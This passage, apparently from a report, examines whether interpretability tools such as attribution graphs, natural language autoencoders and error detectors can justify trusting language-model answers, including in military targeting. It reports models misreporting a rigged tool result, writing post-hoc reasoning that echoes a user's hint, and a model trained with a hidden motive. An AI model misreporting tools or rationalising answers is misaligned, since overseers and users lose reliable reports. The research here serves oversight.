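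The full graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths and removes the least influential ones, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes". The published diagrams, which show a handful of labelled boxes, depend a good deal on these human choices.

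An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or amplify a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the network both identifies the state first and uses a memorised continuation. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin", which raises the probability of the word. A direct connection also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin", bypassing "Texas".

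The interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with "California" features from a graph of the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if the network had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

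There is good evidence about how the model reached its answer, but none of it shows that Austin is the capital of Texas, which the researchers already knew. In the California experiment, the later steps that had turned "Texas" into "Austin" turned "California" into "Sacramento", so the model completed a sentence about Dallas with a false answer. A graph of that altered run would presumably look just as orderly as the original.

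The graph helps a careful reader by dividing the answer into claims to check. The answer is right if Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas, but the reader would still need a source such as an atlas to confirm those claims. On a harder question, where the intermediate steps are less obvious, a list of claims to check could save a lot of time.

Suppose the Texas legislature moves the state government from Austin to Waco a year after Haiku's training data end, and the next morning someone asks the model the same question. The prompt and the network have not changed, so the same features become active, the edges have the same weights, and the model answers "Austin", which is now false. Every intervention would have the same effect as before. Since the graph is equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong, seeing it should not change our estimate of how likely the answer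 is to be right.

People can still reasonably trust the model about state capitals, because capitals almost never move. This inference, which Pollock calls temporal projection, depends on knowing something about American states. It gives less support for trusting the model about a military unit's location, because a unit can move overnight.

A user might still learn from a graph roughly how old the information in an answer is. If the graph shows that "Austin" came from the words of the question and what the network learned in training, with no contribution from any dated document in the prompt, then the information is at least as old as the training data. An operator could treat this like the date on a database entry, as a reason to look for something more recent.

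### Medical questions

Some of the medical examples in the same paper are closer to a targeting recommendation, because the model has to interpret a set of signs. In one, a woman 30 weeks pregnant has abdominal pain, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. The user asks which one other symptom to check for, and the model answers "visual disturbances". The graph runs from the symptoms to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy not named in the prompt, and then to other signs of it. Pregnancy contributes most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's top answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits the other diagnosis represented in the graph, a disorder of the bile system.

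A physician could check this route against medical knowledge of preeclampsia and find it sensible. That check would give a better reason to trust the answer than the graph alone, but like the justifications in Swartout's XPLAIN, it depends on knowledge from outside the program.

In another case, a 45-year-old man has fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model proposes asking about chest pain. Lindsey and colleagues consider this an excellent question because the answer would help distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart. But in the graph, the features for acute coronary syndrome receive only weak input from the listed symptoms, and the researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses. The route to this good question is therefore less clear than the route to the false answer in the Waco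 example. The researchers warn against concluding from these cases that interpretability tools make it safe to trust a model's medical answers without a human expert.

### Familiar names and invented claims

The way a model reaches an answer can be a warning sign. In another of the paper's examples, the model works backwards from an answer the user has hinted at. A circuit that affects whether the model admits it cannot answer is an even better example for the view that mechanism matters.

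Language models sometimes produce invented claims, called hallucinations, because their initial training consists of predicting plausible text. When Lindsey and colleagues ran Haiku without the usual assistant conversation format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", which was a guess because the name was unfamiliar. In the assistant format, the model's response is an apology that it has no definite record of such a person. The researchers traced this apology to a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question and are strengthened by "unknown name" features. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan instead activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group so that the model answers.

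When the researchers amplified the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named sports apparently at random, including chess. Suppressing the same features during the question about Jordan sometimes made the model give an uncertain reply.

The circuit can also misfire without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the attribution graph paper, it declined to answer. Several features from the Jordan example were also active in the Karpathy case, though more weakly, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them enough. The likely explanation is that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch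 off the "can't answer" features, although the network had no reliable record of his papers.

This does bear on whether to believe an answer, because familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether the network has learned the particular fact the user wants. If an operator could see that the model had answered only because the name was familiar, the operator would have an undercutting defeater. The paper might still be Karpathy's, but the answer would support that claim no better than an informed guess. In a hypothetical military case, an analyst asks a language model which brigade occupies a barracks that has been in the news for decades. The name is familiar, so the model gives a plausible brigade. If the barracks had been obscure, the model might have declined to answer, and the analyst would have looked for better information.

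How useful this warning sign is depends on how often it appears among right and wrong answers. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions about who wrote what and gets 80 right. The "known answer" features are only weakly active in 8 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. An answer with weak activity would then have a 40% chance of being right, compared with 90% for the others, which would make the warning very useful. Lindsey and colleagues examined a few prompts and report no such rates. Other researchers have trained classifiers on attribution graphs to predict reasoning errors, which is closer to what an operator would need.

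The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

Even a complete account would help only with errors the model makes when it answers without having learned the fact, because the circuit affects whether it answers in those cases. After the invented move to Waco, the network would still firmly represent Austin as the capital and "Texas" would still be a familiar name, so nothing in the circuit would indicate an error. The same would be true of a falsehood that appeared so often in the training data that the network learned it as thoroughly as a fact.

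### How much of the model a graph captures

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes and call them a biased sample. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If targeting questions resembled their prompts, the graphs would give an operator no satisfying insight about three times out of four.

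Reading a graph also takes more time than an officer has when troops are under fire. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that computing a graph for the open Qwen-3 models takes from a few seconds to a minute or two. But Lindsey and colleagues write that even a trained reader, who may spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes, usually needs one or two hours to understand the overall picture, and testing it can take longer.

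Freezing attention leaves a large gap in the graph, because the method copies attention patterns without explaining them. In one test by Ameisen and colleagues, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865, and it correctly picked option B. The graph traced the letter "B" to features associated with that option but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, because that step took place in the attention patterns. A system that chooses between "military", "civilian" and "unknown" could produce an equally uninformative graph, from which the operator would learn only that the system chose "military" because it had identified "military" as the right option.

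Error terms cause trouble when the input is unusual. When a request for malicious software was written in scrambled capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled text was an error term, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The transcoder had probably learned to reconstruct ordinary text much better than scrambled text. Intercepted messages full of code words and missing letters might cause similar problems.

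The standard graph also omits inactive features, which matter in the familiar-name circuit. When the model invents a paper by Karpathy, it does so because the "can't answer" features are not active enough to prevent it. Researchers can add inactive features to a graph once they suspect that these matter, but there are tens of millions to choose from. They found the ones in this circuit by comparing questions about known and unknown people. A user who sees only the standard graph of one invented answer could easily miss the most important mechanism.

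An attribution graph is *faithful* if the original network really works in the way the graph describes. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence that their graphs assigned to pairs of features with the effect of removing the first feature of each pair from the original network. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the pairs identically. They also made identical changes to the local replacement model and the original network. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar in direction (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs therefore seem to be roughly right about short steps and less dependable about long chains.

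A faithful graph can still have misleading labels. When the researchers charted exactly when each feature was active in their study of addition, they found that they had mislabelled several by relying on examples of text alone. They had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They expected such mistakes to be worse in less orderly subjects. It would be much harder to tell whether a feature responds to military headquarters or to any large building with antennas.

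Because of these gaps, a graph with no visible fault should give an operator little reassurance. For the same reason, Lindsey and colleagues argue that using their method to search an AI system for dangerous reasoning and finding none would justify only a modest increase in confidence, since the method might well have missed it.

### What has improved since

By 2026 researchers had automated much of the interpretation that people had done by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly each input word affects a unit in the network and how strongly that unit affects each possible output. An algorithm groups units with similar roles, and a language model writes a description of each group. A second model then predicts the group's behaviour from the description alone, and the description is rated higher the more closely those predictions correlate with the actual behaviour.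 The graphs are built from the network's own neurons, which avoids errors from a transcoder, but they too do not explain how attention patterns form.

They tested the system on the state-capital task with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and recovered groups corresponding to "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Descriptions written by people and by the language model predicted which inputs mattered to a group about equally well, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. The language model's descriptions were better at predicting effects on the output, at 0.81 against 0.65, possibly because text by a language model is easier for another model to use in scoring. Results varied, and for the inputs to "say Austin" the language model's description scored 0.44 and the human one 0.67. Automation like this could reduce the hours of reading to an amount an operator might manage,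 but the scores measure how well a description fits the network, so they would stay the same if Texas moved its capital and "Austin" became the wrong answer.

Researchers have also become stricter about what counts as faithful. In a large survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, complain that current practice rewards explanations that persuade people over those that match the mechanism. They describe two causal tests that a circuit should pass. It is *necessary* if the behaviour deteriorates when researchers disable the circuit, and *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when they disable everything else:

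necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit ÷ normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the circuit ÷ normal performance

Suppose a model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 80%. If disabling the route through "Texas" reduces this to 20%, the necessity score is 0.75. If the route alone gives "Austin" a probability of 60%, the sufficiency score is also 0.75. Such scores would take account of the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which a simplified diagram might leave out. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour. They also want researchers to test whether a finding holds when they reword the prompt or repeat the analysis with different random starting values.

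Attribution graphs may do badly on that last test. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many of the transcoders' most active features were close copies of single neurons. The remaining features varied more between training runs and matched the original network's computation poorly. In one comparison, features with a close match in a second training run accounted for at most about 30% of activity. Two teams could therefore analyse the same answer from the same model and get graphs with different features. The study did not include the transcoder for Haiku, so the Dallas graph may be more stable than this. The interventions on that graph remain good evidence whatever the transcoder's faults.

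The study also suggests a remedy. After a small correction, a model reduced to its most active neurons predicted the original model's output better than the transcoders did. The transcoders were still better at reconstructing the MLP outputs and picking out very specific concepts. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did much worse on all their measures.

Others want to change the models themselves. Guide Labs, an AI company, argues that tools applied after training have to explain a network that wasn't trained to be explainable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's alternative, Steerling-8B, which passes information through a layer of labelled concepts before choosing its output. The contributions of the concepts, plus an unlabelled remainder, add up exactly to the score of each possible word. By the company's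 own figures, the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It can also link an output to related training data. If those documents had dates, a user might see that everything the model had learned about the capital of Texas was several years old. That information about provenance would probably be more useful in the Waco case than a better graph.

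### What a perfect tool would leave open

A tool with none of these faults would explain the attention patterns, leave no error terms, label every feature correctly, and work on every prompt within a second. It would probably catch many more answers like the one about Karpathy, where the network fills a gap with something plausible. It would also show reliably whether an old caption or an irrelevant detail had produced a recommendation.

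A perfect interpretability tool could show whether the model recalled an answer from training, guessed it, or took it from a supplied document. Researchers could then measure how often each type of answer is right. If recalled facts about state capitals were right 99% of the time, knowing that the model had recalled a capital would be a good reason to believe the answer. But researchers would have to check answers against the world to get that 99%, as they would to get the accuracy rate for any readout.

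Which limit applies to an error depends on whether anything inside the network would be different if the answer were true. If the network had learned which papers Karpathy wrote, its internal activity would presumably differ from what the researchers saw when it guessed, so better tools can help with guesses. If the Texas government moved to Waco after training, nothing inside the network would change. In the invented targeting case, better tools might catch water tanks mistaken for antennas, but they could not show that the militia had moved out.

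## When the model's stated reason is not what produced its answer

An operator is more likely to read a paragraph of reasons than an attribution graph. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and can also list the sources and tools behind a conclusion. This text looks like a justification. It is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer, and researchers have used interpretability tools to find cases where it does not.

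### A calculation that fitted the user's guess

In the 2025 study that also contains the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round the result down to a whole number. The prompt included the user's own answer, 4, which they said they had worked out by hand. The model had no calculator and no good way to find the cosine of such a large number, but it wrote out a calculation in which the cosine was 0.8 and 5 × 0.8 was 4, and concluded that the user was right. The attribution graph showed that the 0.8 depended on the user's 4 and on the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had worked backwards, in effect dividing 4 by 5. When the problem contained the square root of 0.64 instead of the cosine, the graph showed the model actually computing the root.

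The user could easily have mistaken an echo of their own suggestion for an independent check. The graph is therefore an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support that the agreement seemed to give without showing that 4 is wrong. Checking whether 4 is wrong takes a calculator. The cosine of 23,423 is about 0.755 in radians, the usual convention in mathematics, which makes the answer 3, and about 0.92 in degrees, which makes it 4.

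An operator can become overconfident by mistaking a system's repetition of their own hunch for independent support. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operator's hunches about whether buildings are command posts are right 70% of the time. If a system assesses each building for itself, is right 90% of the time and makes its errors independently of the operator's, a hunch it agrees with is right about 95% of the time. If the system just repeats the operator's suggestion, the figure stays at 70%. The Kabul strike cell made a similar mistake without AI when it treated sightings coloured by its own suspicion as new evidence for it.

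The operator can easily check whether the model is echoing a suggestion by asking the question without one, or by asking it again with the opposite suggestion. If the answer follows the suggestion, the operator has learned that the suggestion influenced it, which is the most important thing the graph would have shown.

On Reichenbach's view, working backwards is not wrong in itself. A reader with a calculator can accept or reject the 0.8 whatever the network did. This is a good reason to ignore the mechanism when the reader can check every step. But people often read a model's reasoning because they can't check every step. How far they should trust the text then depends partly on how the model produced it.

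### The tool that returned 492

The other case involves Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model that Anthropic released in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that automated tests revealed a pattern in which the model misreported wrong or surprising tool results, typically by claiming that the tool had returned the expected result.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case in which a user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. Its standing instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told it to report results accurately. The system card gives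 a slightly stronger account, in which the model claimed that the tool had produced the correct answer. That would be a false statement about a source, which is worse than an omission.

Features related to bugs and deception were active during the episode, so the researchers checked whether the model was deliberately misreporting the result. An attribution graph suggested that the model had already computed 491 while processing the question, before it called the tool. An "ends in 91" feature from that earlier computation had more influence on the answer than an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. The deception features became active only after the model had answered. Anthropic concluded that the model had drawn on its earlier computation without planning to deceive, and then recognised the discrepancy.

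A result from a code tool is normally a good reason to believe a sum. The readout shows that the tool did not support 491, so the user loses that reason, even though the answer was right. The user still has one reason to believe it, because the model's unaided arithmetic may be quite reliable on simple problems. In the cosine case, once the user discounts the echo, the only reason left is their own hand calculation.

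Telling the user about both numbers might even have led them to the wrong answer. Suppose code tools are right 99.9% of the time and the model's unaided arithmetic is right 95% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree and one of them is right, the tool is about 50 times as likely as the model to be the one that is right. A careful user who saw both numbers, but didn't know the researchers had rigged the tool, would therefore have chosen the tool's answer, 492. The user should still have been told, because with a working tool, knowing both numbers would lead a careful user to the right answer almost every time.

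The tool's log contained the number 492, so people could discover the conflict without interpretability. The graph showed what caused it, which matters much more to a developer who has to decide whether a model is deceptive than to a user who wants to know the sum.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also examined the 491 case with a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, which describes a model's internal state in words. As a language model processes text, each layer holds a long list of numbers for each token, called an *activation*. An NLA consists of two further language models, both built from copies of the one under study. The *verbalizer* receives a single activation and writes a few short passages about it. The *reconstructor* receives only those passages and tries to rebuild the original numbers:

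activation → description → rebuilt activation

The researchers train the two together, rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation accurately. They score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

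A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than ignoring the description and guessing the average. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first trained it on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read snippets of text and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet ended. The verbalizer starts out imitating another model's guesses, and later training adjusts them.

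In the 491 case, the descriptions suggested that the model had computed its answer in advance, and they mentioned deception only at the misreported answer. The researchers treated this as a hypothesis and tested it with the attribution graph. An NLA can indicate what an activation contains at one point, but not how the network combined pieces of information, so it could not have established on its own which number produced the answer.

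### Why the descriptions can be false

Training rewards a description for making it possible to reconstruct the activation, whether or not the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while giving a wrong account of what it does. Similarly, two cloakroom attendants who agreed on a false name for every coat could still return each coat to its owner. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early result from Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle from activation to description and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

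*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a more direct test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One NLA started training on ordinary summaries and another on summaries that Claude had been asked to make entirely false. After training, the two reconstructed activations almost equally well, with scores of 0.70 and 0.68. Yet 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were implausible given the text it was describing. The first NLA also did badly, with its share of plausible claims falling from 21% to 7.6% during training. Both usually got the last word of the text right, which may be enough to rebuild much of the activation.

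Training did remove material that was merely useless. When the authors added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. They used an old model and a small dataset, so larger NLAs may be more accurate. The post reports that, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA, the text supported 64% of claims about its general theme, 28% of claims about particular people or things, and 24% of claims about specific details. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the passage was about Korean historical records, and the NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention.

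Studies disagree somewhat about whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard training introduces more unsupported details as it continues, even while the descriptions become more useful for predicting what the model will do.

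All these error rates concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text itself. Nobody has a known correct answer against which to check a claim such as "the model is relying on an earlier calculation". Researchers can partly test such claims by planting a fact in the model and seeing whether the NLA finds it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive. Without seeing the training data, an AI auditor with an NLA identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools. The descriptions therefore contained some real information about the model, but the auditor still missed the motive in most attempts.

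Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests closer to the two cases here, which measure whether an NLA can identify that a hint misled a model and whether it can catch a silent fabrication. Performance on every test improved early in training, but prolonged training made some results worse. Bazzani and Mossing improved the results by letting the NLA use activations from several layers and positions, and by reducing its false claims.

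Researchers can also test a description by intervening on the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the NLA's description and converted both versions back into activations. They then added the difference between them to the model's own activation, which changed the rhyme about half the time. This is decent evidence that the description captured something the model was using, at least in this case.

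Šekrst and Geld see a deeper problem in that an NLA's description relates to the computation in the same way a chain of thought does. Training matches each text to a process, and people then read the text as a report on that process. An operator who uses an NLA to check a model's stated reasons is therefore checking one generated text against another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had earlier compared using an NLA with asking the model a follow-up question. They argued that a verbalizer is less able to draw new inferences because it receives only one activation, and that its output may be honest even where the model's answer would not be, because training rewards it for encoding the activation fully. But they concede that a verbalizer could infer things that the activation does not contain. In practice they look for general themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which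 are more often true, and they seek confirmation by other methods.

### Comparing written reasoning with circuits

Researchers can use attribution graphs, rather than a second model's prose, to check whether a model's stated reason produced its answer. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) automated this check with a program called CIE-Scorer and tested it on reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

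Tracing every word of a long argument takes too much memory, so the program selects a few important words in each sentence. It discards words that the model was nearly certain to write, then replaces each of the rest in turn and measures how much the sentence and the model's later predictions change. It builds small attribution graphs around the words with the largest effects, and a neural network condenses each graph into a list of numbers. To represent the written text, the program averages the model's internal activity over all the words of each sentence. It then links the sentences into two networks, one from the graphs and one from the written text, and labels the reasoning unfaithful if the distance between the networks exceeds a threshold.

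The test cases came from a benchmark in which people had labelled individual chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. On logic questions, CIE-Scorer matched the labels 69% of the time, compared with 53% for a language model that judged only the written reasoning. The figures were 78% and 61% on factual questions, 77% and 74% on algebra, and 78% and 70% on biomedical questions. The advantage on algebra is small. The paper's text gives it as 5.4 points, but its table implies 3.3.

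The program also distinguished, to some extent, between kinds of unfaithfulness. In *post-hoc reasoning*, the model settles on an answer and then writes steps to fit it, as Haiku did with the cosine. These cases differed from the graphs mainly in the content of individual sentences. In other cases, each sentence looked reasonable but had little connection to the question or the answer, and the difference was mainly in how the sentences depended on one another.

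These results are encouraging, but people assigned the labels from observable signs of unfaithfulness, without independent knowledge of what the network had done. The program may therefore have partly learned to predict what makes annotators suspicious. It also transferred poorly between mathematics and the other subjects, which suggests that it may not work well on intelligence summaries if it is trained on exam questions.

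The detector's accuracy would also be a problem in use. Suppose 10 of every 100 targeting summaries contain unfaithful reasoning, and the detector catches 78% of those while wrongly flagging 22% of the rest. It would raise about 8 correct alarms and 20 false ones. Even a correct alarm would show only that the stated reasons were not the real ones, so the recommendation could still be right. A perfect detector would have flagged the 491 answer, for example, even though it was correct.

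### Two sources that the system did not use

In the invented building example, suppose that a language model writes the operator's summary, which lists a satellite image and a radio intercept as corroborating the identification of the building as a command post. A readout then indicates that the network used neither, and that the label came from the four-year-old database entry. The operator no longer has reason to think that two further sources led the system to the same conclusion, but has no new reason to think the building is an ambulance office. The image and the intercept are unchanged as evidence and may still support the identification.

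The operator should stop counting the summary as corroboration and check whether the readout is right, preferably without relying on another generated description. The system's log should show whether the software retrieved the image and the intercept. If it did, a technician can run the system again without them. An unchanged recommendation would suggest that they made little difference. The technician should also restore them and remove the database entry, to see whether the image and the intercept would have been enough without it.

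Someone then has to examine the sources. A recent image of armed men guarding the gate would support the identification regardless of what the network did with it. An intercept of only frequent short transmissions would add little, since ambulance dispatchers make those too. If there is no intercept, the model invented it, and the operator should not rely on anything else in the summary without checking it.

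Until someone has done this, the summary contributes nothing to the verification that Article 57 requires. The recommendation may turn out to be correct, as 491 was, but the operator would not have known that when deciding. If the operator has no time to look at the sources, they should give the recommendation only as much weight as a four-year-old database entry deserves. They should also report the mismatch, because other units may be acting on summaries from the same system.

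## Predicting reasoning errors from attribution graphs

CIE-Scorer predicts whether a model's written reasons match its computation, not whether its answer is right. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta presented a method for predicting correctness, *Circuit-based Reasoning Verification* (CRV), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026, first released in October 2025). CRV uses the attribution graph of a single reasoning step to estimate whether that step contains an error. The study is probably the best evidence so far that a mechanistic readout can indicate whether an answer is right.

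### From a graph to an error score

CRV has four stages, which the researchers applied to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They first trained a transcoder for each layer's MLP and replaced the MLPs with the transcoders. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at a time. They then had the model solve problems step by step and built an attribution graph at the last token of each step.

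In the third stage, they reduced each graph to a fixed list of numbers. They kept the parts that accounted for about 80% of the influence on the output, then counted the active features and measured how strongly each was activated. They also recorded how densely the features were connected and the length of the shortest route from the prompt to the output. The list includes ordinary signs of uncertainty, such as the probability of the model's top choice for the next token. They then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to recognise which lists go with wrong steps and to give each new step an error score.

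The classifier doesn't use the meanings of features, so its score would be the same if a "Texas" feature were replaced by an "antenna" feature with the same activity and connections. Misleading labels therefore can't affect the score, but the score is only a warning and doesn't give a person a reason they can examine.

### How the researchers knew which steps were wrong

Zhao and colleagues generated single-digit arithmetic expressions and Boolean expressions, which combine "true" and "false" using "and", "or" and "not". They also used GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics word problems.

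A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, was given the correct final answer and judged every step. For the arithmetic and Boolean problems, the researchers also asked the small model to restate the remaining expression after each step, and a program compared its value with that of the original. For example, if the model started with (3 + 5) × 2 and now had 8 × 2, the step passed because both equal 16. The researchers kept a step only when the judge and the program agreed. The word problems had no such check, so their labels came from the judge alone, with a manual review of a substantial sample.

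Four of the researchers also labelled about 700 arithmetic and Boolean steps. They agreed with one another on 87.3% of the steps and with the judge on 84.1%. Most disagreements were about steps that came after an earlier mistake. If a model miscalculates 5 + 9 as 15 and then correctly adds 7 to get 22, people can reasonably differ about whether the second step is right. The researchers avoided this problem by discarding all steps after the first error in each solution.

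### How well the scores worked

The study's main measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct step. Random scores would get 50%, and a perfect ranking would get 100%.

To estimate how many false alarms to expect, we need the *false positive rate*, the share of correct steps that the detector wrongly flags. AUROC does not give this rate. The rate depends on the score threshold for flagging a step, and Zhao and colleagues report it at the threshold that catches 95% of the wrong steps.

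| Task | Steps that were wrong | AUROC, CRV | AUROC, best other method | False positive rate, CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.47% | 76.45% | 37.09% |
| Boolean | 0.2% | 75.87% | 58.81% | 79.17% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.17% | 62.55% | 79.61% |

The arithmetic result is impressive, and the other two are modest. CRV could also predict some mistakes before the model wrote them. When the researchers computed the graph at the end of the previous step, the AUROC on arithmetic was still about 86%.

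The comparison with other methods makes CRV look somewhat better than it is. Its strongest rivals were simple scores computed from the model's output probabilities or the raw numbers behind them, with no training on labelled steps. The study also included two trained probes, which did little better than chance, but no classifier trained on the written text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a text classifier on long mathematical solutions by Qwen3 models. The probe predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 81%, while the classifier, which used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 77% to 78%. The probe's lead fell short of the five points that the researchers had decided in advance to require before crediting it with using internal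 information. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found that internal activity added about three percentage points or less to predictions of correctness. Graphs may well do better than these probes, but text features take almost no computation, whereas CRV's developers say it takes far too much for routine use.

### Patterns that do not carry over

CRV was poor at detecting errors in subjects it had not been trained on. When trained on arithmetic and tested on GSM8K, it had an AUROC of 57.04%, below the 62.55% that the best simple score achieved without training. When trained on Boolean problems, it scored 44.37% on GSM8K, which is worse than chance. The poor result from arithmetic training is rather surprising, since GSM8K's word problems consist largely of arithmetic. Training on all three subjects together restored the GSM8K figure to 70.62%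 and kept arithmetic at 90.51%, though the Boolean result fell to 65.18%. A single detector can apparently learn several kinds of error if it has seen examples of each.

A detector may also need retraining whenever the developer replaces the model. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) found that the attention patterns associated with false answers differed across three families of language models.

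Results for images, which matter more in targeting than arithmetic does, are weaker so far. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) built graphs for 150 answers that Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave about pictures. Five measurements of each graph's shape predicted which answers contained invented content with an AUROC of 68%, on a test where random guessing happened to score 55%.

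### Correcting a mistake through one feature

Statistical patterns might accompany errors without helping to cause them. To test whether CRV had found causes, Zhao and colleagues changed what it pointed to. Given the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14. It then multiplied 14 by 7 when it should have added the remaining 7 first, and finished with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the researchers traced the flag to an unusually active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplying. They reran the solution up to that step and set the feature to zero. The model then added 14 and 7 and reached the right answer, 147.

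In another problem, −(5 + (4 × 9)), the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, and the answer changed from −42 to the correct −41. In both cases the graph had evidently helped them find a feature that affected the answer. But the study reports only these two examples and does not measure how often such a change fixes an error or disrupts a correct step. The researchers also already knew the right answers. Suppressing multiplication would do harm in a problem that required it, and an operator who did not already know what the model should have done could not tell whether the change would help or harm.

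### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

Consider 10,000 steps from the Boolean problems. With 0.2% of them wrong, they contain 20 errors and 9,980 correct steps. At the threshold that catches 95% of errors, the detector finds 19 of the 20. It also flags 79.17% of the correct steps, which is about 7,900. The share of flags that point to real errors is therefore:

errors caught ÷ (errors caught + correct steps flagged) = 19 ÷ (19 + 7,901) ≈ 0.24%

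About 1 in 400 flagged steps contains a real error, compared with 1 in 500 steps picked at random, so checking flagged steps is only slightly better than checking random ones.

The results are better for arithmetic, because errors are more common and the detector is more accurate. In 10,000 steps there are 120 errors, and the detector catches 114 of them while also flagging about 3,660 correct steps. About 1 flagged step in 33 is an error, compared with 1 step in 83 overall. On GSM8K, about 1 flagged step in 13 is an error. This is the best rate of the three, even though the detector has its lowest AUROC there, because about 1 GSM8K step in 15 is wrong to begin with.

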